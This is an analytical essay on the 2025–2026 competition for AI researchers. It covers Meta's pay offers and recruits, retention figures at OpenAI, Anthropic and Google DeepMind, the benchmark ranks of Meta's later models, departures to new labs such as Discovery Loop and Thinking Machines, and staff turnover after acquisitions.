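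That general sense can save a lab a lot of time, especially if the lab has little compute. If it leads the rival to skip 15 experiments that would each have occupied all its experimental chips for two days, the rival saves 30 days. With a tenth of the chips, each experiment would have taken 20 days, and the saving would be 300 days. A smaller lab couldn't have spared the time to run all 15, but it would still have wasted more of its year on the ones it tried.

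A new hire's advice could also be wrong. An idea that failed on one lab's data may work on a rival's, and a confident newcomer could talk the rival out of trying it. The laser builders who thought their electrodes had to be perfect lost about six months this way.

### One hire or a whole team

A team that moves together can bring some of what one researcher has to leave behind. Its members may remember enough between them to rebuild the old software quickly, and they can correct one another's mistakes. They also know how to work together. A team of six includes up to 15 pairs who have already done so. A company that bids for individual stars, as Meta did in 2025, risks hiring six people from six labs who have never worked with each other. If Jaravel and colleagues are right that these partnerships take several projects to develop, the company can't create them immediately by spending more.

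Some of a lab's knowledge may not belong to any one person. In a 2010 book reviewed by Taber, Collins argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge is collective. Collins was writing about whole societies, but something similar could be true of a large training project. The data team knows what it removed from the training text, and the engineers know which chips are unreliable. They solve problems by talking to each other, so a rival that hires one of them gets only part of the knowledge they use.

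But hiring a team doesn't guarantee success. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equities business took 70 people to County NatWest, a British bank's American securities firm. Most of the stars left within two years because they couldn't rebuild their business there, according to Groysberg and colleagues. An AI team that joined a company without enough chips could have the same problem.

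The difference between one hire and a team matters most after one lab buys another. If one researcher then leaves for a rival, the rival avoids some mistakes and may hear a few good ideas, but the buyer still has everyone else. For the rival to become comparably good at training models, several people who work closely together would have to join it at about the same time, and it would need enough compute for their work.

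## What did the bidding wars of 2025 and 2026 buy?

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offered some AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars each. About a year later, an independent tester ranked its models close to the best, though never first. When the tester rebuilt its index in October 2026, Meta's models fell much further behind. It is hard to say how much the new researchers contributed to the recovery, because Meta was also spending enormous sums on data centres and overhauling its AI work.

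### Whom Meta hired

The campaign followed Meta's disappointing release in April 2025 of Llama 4, the latest in a series of models that anyone could download. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, called its reception tepid and linked Meta's recruiting to the need to catch up with OpenAI, Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Meta had also lost much of its earlier team. By August 2025 only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Llama still worked there, according to Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*.

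In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labels the data AI models learn from. That price values the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer, and key members of his team also joined Meta. The Decoder (2025) reported that attracting skilled staff was a reason for the investment, so the deal looks like an acqui-hire (buying a company to hire its staff), though Meta bought only a minority stake.

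Wang and Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Daniel Gross, who had been chief executive of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, joined them.

Most of the publicly named researchers came from OpenAI. Meta signed Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only in late 2024, after leaving Google DeepMind. A few days later it signed Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Yu had led OpenAI's Perception team, Fortune reported, and the four had worked on models including o1 and o3, which are reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had also worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, followed.

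Meta also hired Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on AI models, and reportedly two engineers from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. It hired Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up he co-founded that is led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

The Zurich three had moved together from DeepMind to OpenAI before Meta hired them, and several of Meta's other recruits had been colleagues at OpenAI. If the studies of analysts and inventors are a guide, these groups should have lost less in the move to Meta than Pang or Tulloch did. But the groups still had to learn to work with one another, with Wang's people and with Meta's existing staff.

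### What the offers were worth

The best-known figure, a signing bonus of around $100 million, is also one of the least reliable. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had made "giant offers" to many OpenAI staff, with bonuses of that size and even higher yearly pay. He was competing with Meta for the same people, and The Decoder suggested he may have been trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing it to offer more. A researcher who has heard that others are getting $100 million may feel insulted by an offer of $20 million.

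In an internal meeting that leaked, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman's account dishonest and exaggerated. He said only a small group of senior leaders had received very large offers, and that these were more complex than a cash bonus. Bosworth presumably knew what Meta was paying, but he had a reason to play the figures down, because he was talking to employees who might have wondered why they hadn't received $100 million offers.

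Beyer also denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. Because he knew his own contract, his denial is good evidence that he didn't get one, but it is almost no evidence about what anyone else received.

The most useful general figure came from Wired, which cited several people with direct knowledge of the deals and reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. It reported that OpenAI employees received at least ten such offers. Some of the stock vested immediately. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years, and someone who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested. Shares in a listed company that vest at once are almost as good as cash.

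This may explain much of the argument between Altman and Bosworth. A package that delivers $100 million in its first year, mostly in shares, could look like a signing bonus to the company losing the researcher, and Meta could still truthfully deny that it was one.

Bloomberg put Pang's package at more than $200 million over several years, and Apple declined to make a counter-offer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tulloch turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He joined a few months later, possibly on different terms.

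Even the lower figures were far outside the normal range. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts top pay in the field at about $500,000 in 2017. Lutz says the highest base salary for Meta's research engineers is $440,000 and that shares and bonuses can double or triple that, to about $1.3 million a year at most. A $300 million package over four years averages $75 million a year, more than 50 times as much.

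### How OpenAI and Anthropic replied

OpenAI paid people more to stay. It paid a larger share of compensation in stock than competitors did, let new employees' stock vest faster, and gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Bosworth said Altman was also making counter-offers.

Faster vesting makes a job more attractive but gives the employee less reason to stay. Suppose a researcher receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the researcher quits after one year, they forfeit $6 million, which a rival has to pay if it wants to make up the loss. If the shares vest over two years instead, the loss is only $4 million. Meta's offers already compensated recruits for stock they gave up by leaving. OpenAI's change made its staff slightly cheaper to hire away, although it may have needed the change to recruit them.

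At Anthropic, Amodei refused to match individual offers. He argued that it would be unfair to pay one engineer ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, happened to pick that engineer's name. There is also a financial argument for the policy. If five of a lab's 100 equally good researchers received offers of $50 million, matching only those offers would cost $250 million and give the other 95 a reason to seek offers of their own. Paying all 100 the same amount would cost $5 billion.

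Amodei said several employees had turned Meta down and some wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. He thought Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in a company's mission. Jackson cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire that seem to support him. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

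But those two-year periods had ended by early 2025, before Meta's campaign began. They show that Anthropic was already good at keeping people, but they can't show whether refusing to match Meta's offers worked. The only evidence on that is the two reported departures, which are too few to draw a conclusion from.

As OpenAI and Anthropic neared public listings in 2026, they could offer recruits pre-listing shares, which Meta couldn't easily match. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but people who receive them before a listing can gain a great deal if the price rises. Staff gave that chance as one reason for the recent departures from Google DeepMind. Musk had made a similar argument in 2025, when he called Meta's offers "insane" and said xAI's equity had more room to grow. Someone who joins with $10 million in shares has $30 million if the company's value triples. Meta's shares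 are less likely to triple because it is already one of the world's most valuable companies.

This probably keeps people from leaving for a while. An OpenAI or Anthropic researcher with valuable unvested shares has a strong reason not to leave just before a listing. After the listing, once any restrictions on early sales end, researchers with vested shares can sell them and will be freer to join a rival or start a company. Few departures in the year before a listing would therefore be weak evidence that a lab had solved its retention problem.

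### What Meta released

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, when the division was about nine months old. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from all the major labs, combines several test results into one score, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the new model 52, behind only three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two versions of Llama 4 had scored 18 and 13 when they came out.

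Some of that jump reflects a change in the kind of model. Muse Spark reasons at length before answering, which the Llama 4 models behind the earlier scores did not do, and a lab can expect a large gain from adding reasoning to an ordinary model. Muse Spark was also weaker in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta presented Muse Spark as proof that a new design worked and said larger models would follow.

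Improvements came quickly after that. The table compares each later release with the highest-scoring rival that Artificial Analysis had tested at about the same time.

| Meta's model | Date of score (2026) | Score | Leading rival | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | September | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
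| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
| Muse Wonder, on the rebuilt index | November | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 14 |

Artificial Analysis revised its tests several times, so the gaps between models matter more than the scores. The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the same model at 43 in July. Meta was catching up on each version of the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put Meta level with Musk's lab in third place among American labs. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported that by September only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher than the preview version. The version anyone could buy scored 61 and cost less per task than any other model scoring 59 or more.

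Meta passed OpenAI for a time. Its September preview was one point ahead of OpenAI's best model. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored three points more than GPT-6 Astra (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*).

Then Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that 60% of the score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places. Muse Spark 1.3, which had ranked third eight weeks earlier, now scores 37, compared with a median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page. Rivals released in the meantime don't explain all of the fall.

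One likely cause is the choice of tests. The September model rose mainly because of its results on a test of agents doing banking tasks and another of office work, and neither counts towards the new score. Meta may also have tuned its models towards well-known public tests, which private questions would expose. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but both suggest that Meta was further from the frontier in September than its ranking implied.

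The 14-point gap may overstate how far behind Meta is, though, because it is based on Muse Wonder rather than Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers to its coding tool. Meta also does better when price is taken into account. In November its small model, Muse Ember, matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

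### How much credit the hires deserve

The timing fits the idea that the hires mattered. Meta recruited people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and its next model was a reasoning model far better than its last. Meta already had plenty of chips when it built Llama 4, so a shortage of compute does not obviously explain that model's failure. Improving on it required some other change, and Meta had put new people in charge of the work.

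But a lot changed at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* dates an overhaul of the company's AI efforts to about August 2025 and describes rebuilding its foundations. Meta also plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years on developing advanced AI, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), an average of more than $200 billion a year. Fifty researchers paid $75 million a year each would cost $3.75 billion a year, less than 2% of that.

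Given this comparison, the offers could make sense, because if 50 people make $200 billion of spending even 2% more productive, they are worth what they cost. Their contribution is hard to detect, though, because the other 98% of the money also went to things that improve models.

Other labs' progress is another reason for caution. In July the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored the same as Muse Spark 1.1, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored three points more than Muse Spark 1.2. Neither Chinese developer is known to have bid for OpenAI's staff. So Meta might have made most of its recovery with cheaper researchers, by studying published work and using its chips well. Testing this would require comparing Meta with an otherwise identical company that bought the same chips but hired nobody from OpenAI.

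The money also didn't guarantee that people would stay. Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after roughly a year. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that his reasons were unclear and that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant, so Meta had his help up to the launch. Sixteen days before that report, Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, had moved to Meta after returning to OpenAI earlier in the year, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

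Tulloch's departure is a single, unusually prominent case, so it doesn't show how many of the 2025 recruits have left. It does show how hard it is to retain someone through pay alone, since a person who has already earned tens of millions of dollars can afford to give up the next payment.

### Does bidding weaken leaders or shut out small labs?

On an optimistic reading, bidding wars stop any lab from getting too far ahead, because a rich rival can hire the people behind the leader's success. OpenAI lost at least nine known researchers to Meta in 2025. Altman first said that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, judged him at least partly wrong after four more left. One OpenAI engineer called their departure a "huge loss".

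The loss did not cripple OpenAI, which still had two of the three highest-scoring models when Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in October 2026. Meta's campaign seems to have raised Meta more than it set OpenAI back, as one would expect if researchers take ideas to a new lab while their old lab keeps using them. Raising a competitor is still enough to shrink a lead. Meta went from Llama 4 to within a few points of the leader in about 17 months, which offers some comfort to anyone worried about a single dominant lab, even if the later tests make the recovery look less complete.

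On a pessimistic reading, bidding sets a price only the richest companies can pay. One package of $75 million a year would take 7.5% of the budget of a start-up with $1 billion to spend each year, but less than 0.04% of the budget of a company spending $200 billion.

Small labs have lost important people. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta, and Thinking Machines lost two co-founders to larger companies. These cases don't prove that high pay keeps small labs from competing. Thinking Machines was still releasing models in November 2026, and nobody knows what either start-up would have built if its leaders had stayed. But losing one of a handful of founders hurts a small lab much more than losing nine researchers hurts a company of OpenAI's size.

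Besides cash, start-ups can offer shares, which cost them nothing immediately and might multiply in value. They can also give researchers more control. Some OpenAI employees doubted they would have as much influence at Meta, and Tulloch at first turned down an offer worth more than a billion dollars. Anthropic was a start-up of former OpenAI employees five years ago. But these advantages weaken over time if the start-up's shares don't rise or its researchers can't get enough chips to test their ideas.

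Chips may also be the underlying cause of the high pay. Suppose a researcher can make a lab's spending 1% more productive. That is worth $2 billion a year to a lab that spends $200 billion a year, but only $10 million to a lab that spends $1 billion. The larger lab can therefore justify offering 200 times as much. A cap on salaries would do little for the smaller lab, because the researcher would still have more chips to work with at the larger one.

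If this is right, bidding helps a rich follower catch a leader that has fewer chips, as Meta hoped to do. But if the leader also had the most chips, bidding would help it stay ahead, since it could outbid other labs for both its own staff and theirs.

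## Do the moves scatter talent or gather it in a few labs?

AI workers have gathered in a small share of companies, but which companies those are has kept changing. Among frontier labs, the moves that outsiders have measured since 2023 have been mainly to Anthropic. These moves helped Anthropic catch up when it was behind. Since July 2026 its models have been at or near the top of Artificial Analysis' rankings, so the moves may now be widening a lead.

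### Moves between listed firms, 2010–2022

The broadest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who measured how evenly AI workers spread across companies and how hiring related to a company's value. They used about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs to trace moves among 23,596 listed companies based in the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia. They counted a move as an AI move if the title or description of the job the person left matched at least one of 213 terms, such as "deep learning".

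In 2010, the 10% of companies that hired the most people from AI jobs made 55.8% of all such hires. By 2022, the top 10% made 73.0%. Hiring for other work was even more concentrated, with the top 10% making about 83% of hires throughout the period, so AI was becoming more like the rest of the labour market.

Part of the rise may reflect the growing number of AI moves. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight companies in the data hired anyone from an AI job, and each hired the same number, so hiring looks perfectly equal. With hundreds of moves, some companies will hire far more than others even if none has a lasting advantage.

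Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly past hiring attracts new hires. Their American figures imply that a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about 11 times as many new ones, so its advantage would compound slowly. Outside AI, it could expect about nine times as many. But they didn't separate the effect of past hiring from a company's general appeal. Google may have kept hiring because it paid well and had plenty of chips, whether or not its earlier recruits attracted anyone.

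Another of their results suggests that leading positions are less secure in AI than in other work. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from others with high scores, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of core companies in the AI ranking stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the ranking for other work.

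That turnover is less reassuring than it sounds, because the American core contained roughly 225 companies in 2022. The top five were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, and the top ten included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. A company near the cut-off might drop out because it hired three fewer data scientists than the year before. A quarter of the core could change every year while the same five companies stayed at the top.

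The results also apply only loosely to frontier labs. The search terms include "logistic regression" and "semiconductor", so the data include many people who have never trained a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed companies, so moves to and from them don't appear, and DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet. Li and colleagues stopped at 2022, partly because later records of moves are less complete, so the data miss almost everything after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

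### Hires and departures at frontier labs

Zeki Data's analysis of ten companies covers the period missing from Li and colleagues' data. Nolan reports Zeki's figures for how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

| Company | Period | Hires per departure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
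| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

All four companies were still hiring more of these people than they lost. Much of their growth must have come from outside the four, since moves between them don't change their combined staff. The comparison between them is rough because the latest DeepMind figure covers a quarter that was only about two-thirds over when Zeki compiled its data in August, while the rivals' figures cover the whole of the previous year.

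A ratio of hires to departures also doesn't measure an employee's chance of leaving, because it depends on how fast the lab is growing. Suppose one lab has 1,000 researchers, loses 100 in a year and hires 200. Another, growing faster, has 100, loses ten and hires 220. The first hires two people for each departure and the second hires 22, but a researcher at either lab has the same 10% chance of leaving.

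Zeki's growth estimates allow a rough correction. If Anthropic's research staff grew by 152% in a year while it hired 22 people for each departure, a net gain of 21, then about seven people left for every 100 it had at the start. The same calculation for OpenAI, with 97% growth and its own hiring ratio, gives about 21. By this estimate, OpenAI's staff were about three times as likely to leave as Anthropic's. The growth rates seem to be averages over several years, while the hiring ratios cover only 2025, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

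SignalFire (2025) found a smaller difference in an earlier period. About 33% of the people OpenAI hired had left within two years, compared with 20% at Anthropic. These figures cover all employees, including those who never worked on a model.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and it put the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic at nearly 11 to 1. "More likely" suggests a difference in each engineer's chance of moving, but SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for the labs' sizes. If OpenAI had 2,000 engineers and lost 80 to Anthropic, while Anthropic had 500 and lost ten to OpenAI, eight times as many engineers would have moved to Anthropic as to OpenAI, but an OpenAI engineer would have been only twice as likely to switch (4% against 2%).

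The ratio of moves between two labs can be a misleading measure of how well each keeps its staff. DeepMind's two-year retention was 78%, almost the same as Anthropic's 80%, despite the 11-to-1 ratio between them. SignalFire acknowledges that some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic is a popular start-up and DeepMind is a larger lab with many long-serving staff.

SignalFire and Zeki both relied on public information, without access to the labs' payrolls. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, some of which are wrong or out of date. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. SignalFire is a venture investor that uses its database to help the start-ups it funds recruit, and it holds up Anthropic as an example to them. Zeki is a data company that gains publicity from striking results. Their figures may still be right, and both firms find that Anthropic gains more people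 than it loses, but small differences between labs deserve little weight.

Sixty percent of DeepMind's recent leavers went to just three rich companies: Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, however, Zeki found that DeepMind's dominance had weakened. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, and Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained most from the decline. In Asia and the Pacific, local companies such as ByteDance and Sakana AI are also increasing their share.

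### The departures from Google

Google's losses became more visible in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper went to Anthropic in the same week. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that the departures had raised doubts about Google's ability to stay at the frontier.

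Jumper, Adler and Pritzel fit the pattern of colleagues who leave together, which should help them keep more of their productivity. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind, though not all at once or for the same place. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects, including its Gemini models, over the preceding year. So Google had already broken up much of the team before Jumper resigned.

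It is less clear that Google is losing ground in language models. Nolan reports a net loss there because 19.2% of DeepMind's recent leavers specialised in language models or in systems that also handle images and sound, compared with 15.6% of its new staff. But DeepMind hired more people than it lost. At two hires per departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists, and 200 hires would include about 31. DeepMind would have had a net loss only if it had hired fewer than about 1.2 people per departure. The departing specialists may still have been better or more experienced than the new ones, which Zeki's percentages don't measure.

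### New labs

Some of the best-known people who left Google started companies instead of joining a rival. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that far more researchers than usual were starting their own companies and bringing friends with them. David Silver, who led the work behind the game-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round at a $5.1 billion valuation. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou had left Google in 2024 to found Reflection AI.

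The most prominent new lab is Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 after 27 years at the company, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, formerly one of Gemini's leaders. The lab aims to have AI agents propose experiments, run them and learn from the results, starting with machine learning research. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced in December that the lab had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff.

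This looks like talent scattering, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an investor in Discovery Loop. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that Dean and Ghemawat left on good terms, though Alphabet's shares still fell by more than 4% that day. If Discovery Loop succeeds, Alphabet will gain financially even without access to its methods. A shareholder isn't automatically entitled to a company's trade secrets, and neither announcement mentions a deal to share them.

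It is harder to tell whether these labs have the money to use what their founders know. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). That round and the first rounds of Discovery Loop, Ineffable Intelligence and Thinking Machines total about $5.3 billion, less than 3% of what Meta plans to spend in an average year.

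A new lab trails large companies by less in research than in money, because it has few customers and can use nearly all of its chips for experiments. A large company uses many of its chips to answer users' requests. Dean wrote that Discovery Loop already runs experiments on a scale comparable with much larger organisations, and that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere. He didn't say which measures he used. He was also announcing an investment and advertising for staff, so the second claim especially needs better evidence. The company had yet to show that a small team could match a frontier lab's models.

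### Thinking Machines and the return to OpenAI

Thinking Machines shows how quickly a larger lab can reverse the scattering. Mira Murati took 20 colleagues when she left OpenAI in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Her company raised about $2 billion the following July at a valuation of about $12 billion. The Next Web (2026) reported that Zuckerberg offered roughly $1 billion to buy the company, and that Meta turned to recruiting its founders one by one after the offer failed.

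In January 2026 OpenAI hired back two co-founders of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, and an early researcher there, Sam Schoenholz. Two more people left the lab the same week, one of them for OpenAI. Murati had dismissed Zoph, reportedly telling staff it was for "unethical conduct", but OpenAI said it did not share her concerns. Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in the summer, saying she wanted a more focused role, and days later news broke that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). With Andrew Tulloch's move to Meta in 2025, Thinking Machines had lost four of its six co-founders in about a year.

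Estimates of the wider loss differ. The Next Web counted nine departures from the founding group by April (five to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI) and called this a majority. A month later, newscontroller's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) put the loss at a third of the founding team. The two sources probably defined the team differently. If the team was Murati and the 20 people who came with her, nine departures would be 43% of it.

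Kahn and Goldman (2026), in Fortune's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, noted that a start-up can't match the cash that large companies offer to many employees. Its shares are a riskier bet than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may struggle to get enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher told them the January departures were mainly about money, though some staff had also been frustrated by unclear product plans. The same person speculated that OpenAI might have been trying to disrupt the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

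If that was the aim, it hasn't worked so far. In September, Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the company's proposed value at $40 billion or more, over three times the 2025 figure. Nvidia's investment could also make chips easier to get.

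Thinking Machines kept hiring too. TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* put its staff at about 140 and named recruits from Meta, Apple and Microsoft. One of them, Liliang Ren, had spent two and a half years on Microsoft's AI team, training OpenAI models for code. So while OpenAI was rehiring people from Thinking Machines, some knowledge of OpenAI's models was reaching the start-up through a hire from Microsoft.

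In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model that anyone can download (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). This spreads some of the founders' know-how much further than their moves could, because other developers can study and adapt the model without hiring anyone. But they can't learn everything about how the company trained the model from the release.

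Two of the three researchers OpenAI rehired in January stayed less than eight months. Zoph had left again by June, and Metz moved to Meta in August. Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits also left quickly, some of them for OpenAI. Researchers who move like this take ideas to each company they join, but most of those companies are already near the frontier.

### Professors who join labs

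Universities are the other main source of senior researchers, and researchers have long left them for companies. Economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Even then, more than two-thirds of them (149) took jobs in industry, while the other 62 left to found start-ups.

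More recent moves have gone to the same few labs that hire from one another. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (in Chinese) relays a July 2026 report by The Information naming four academics who moved that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic, and Rahul Jain took leave from the University of Southern California to work at Google DeepMind. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year.

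Four people are too few to establish a trend, but a broader study, *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, also found that researchers tend to move to large companies. It reports that young researchers joining established firms, defined as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, drove the growth in moves from universities to industry. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count, so the result applies more to companies like Google and Microsoft.

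The same study found that researchers who left universities for good published 65% fewer papers a year and filed far more patents. They also earned 63% more than similar academics who moved between universities. A published paper reaches every lab at once, so when researchers publish less, rival labs have to rely more on hiring people to learn what those researchers are doing.

A professor also trains students who go on to different employers. If ten of a professor's doctoral students join five labs, they bring some of the professor's methods to all five. A professor who joins one lab mainly teaches colleagues there, and the loss to other labs grows over time as fewer students graduate.

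Part-time posts used to soften this effect, because a researcher could work for a company and still teach. Professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer. In Fortune (2025), a New York University professor said they had, because intense competition led companies to offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI labs to stay there, saying it would be very hard to give up the resources in industry and return to students with very little equipment.

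### When moves help the lab that is ahead

A lead depends most on which labs gain researchers on balance and which lose them. In the earlier example, the leader made 12 innovations a year, the runner-up made 10, and secrets lasted a year. Suppose each lab has 1,000 researchers and its output rises or falls in proportion to their number.

| Moves in a year | Leader's innovations per year | Runner-up's innovations per year | Difference |
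| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 in each direction | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 from the leader to the runner-up | 10.8 | 11 | −0.2 |
| 100 from the runner-up to the leader | 13.2 | 9 | 4.2 |

When two labs exchange equal numbers of researchers, neither changes size, but ideas move between them. This narrows the gap because the leader has more secrets to lose. If the extra moves all go to the runner-up, the leader also loses its advantage in speed.

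Moves towards the leader more than double the difference in speed. The gap would stay at two innovations only if secrets lasted less than six months instead of a year. But secrets would probably last longer, because fewer people would leave the leader and reveal them. The calculation exaggerates the effect of staff numbers if labs are short of chips, because extra researchers would then add less to the leader's output. It also treats all researchers as equally good, though the leader may be able to choose the best.

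Ambitious researchers have a reason to join the leading lab. Axios reports that they weigh a company's prospects of leading the field, along with factors such as money, chips and trust in its leaders. A lab that pulls ahead could therefore find hiring easier, which would help it pull further ahead.

Anthropic may already benefit from this, but its secrets can still leak. If it had 2,000 researchers and 7% left each year, that would be 140 people, and a rival could learn a particular idea from just one of them. These leaks limit a lead most when the researchers join well-equipped companies that are not far behind.

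The flow towards Anthropic could also reverse once the company is public and staff can sell their shares. Axios reports that Amodei has already worried about new recruits joining for the money instead of the mission.

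## When a lab is bought or merged, do its researchers stay?

Most stay at first, but they leave faster than the buyer's regular hires. In a large American study, about a third of acquired workers left within a year. California law lets a buyer hold some of a start-up's owners to a non-compete, but large AI companies seem to give up that protection in the license-and-hire deals they favour.

### Acquired workers and ordinary hires

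*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census Bureau records to follow the staff of about 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. In the first year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of similar people the buyers had hired directly.

Kim matched each acquired worker with someone who joined the same buyer in the same year, had worked elsewhere before, and was of the same gender and a similar age and pay level. The gap therefore can't come from differences between buyers or from comparing newcomers with long-serving staff. But the records don't include job titles, so some pairs may have matched an engineer with a sales manager.

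Kim's explanation is that acquired workers didn't choose their new employer. Someone who applies to a large company has accepted its procedures, whereas a start-up's staff usually hear about a sale after the founders and investors have agreed to it. To test this, Kim scored firms by how often their former employees had moved to young companies instead of established ones. Acquired workers left more often if their start-up scored higher than the buyer. Such a mismatch made almost no difference among ordinary hires, presumably because they had known what they were joining.

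The records also don't separate resignations from dismissals. Kim left out people who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters, which removes those the buyer never meant to keep. Start-ups with patents lost staff at about the same rate as those without. If buyers had wanted only the technology, they would probably have dismissed more people from the start-ups with patents. Whether people resigned or were dismissed matters less for the spread of know-how than for Kim's theory, since a dismissed engineer can also join a rival.

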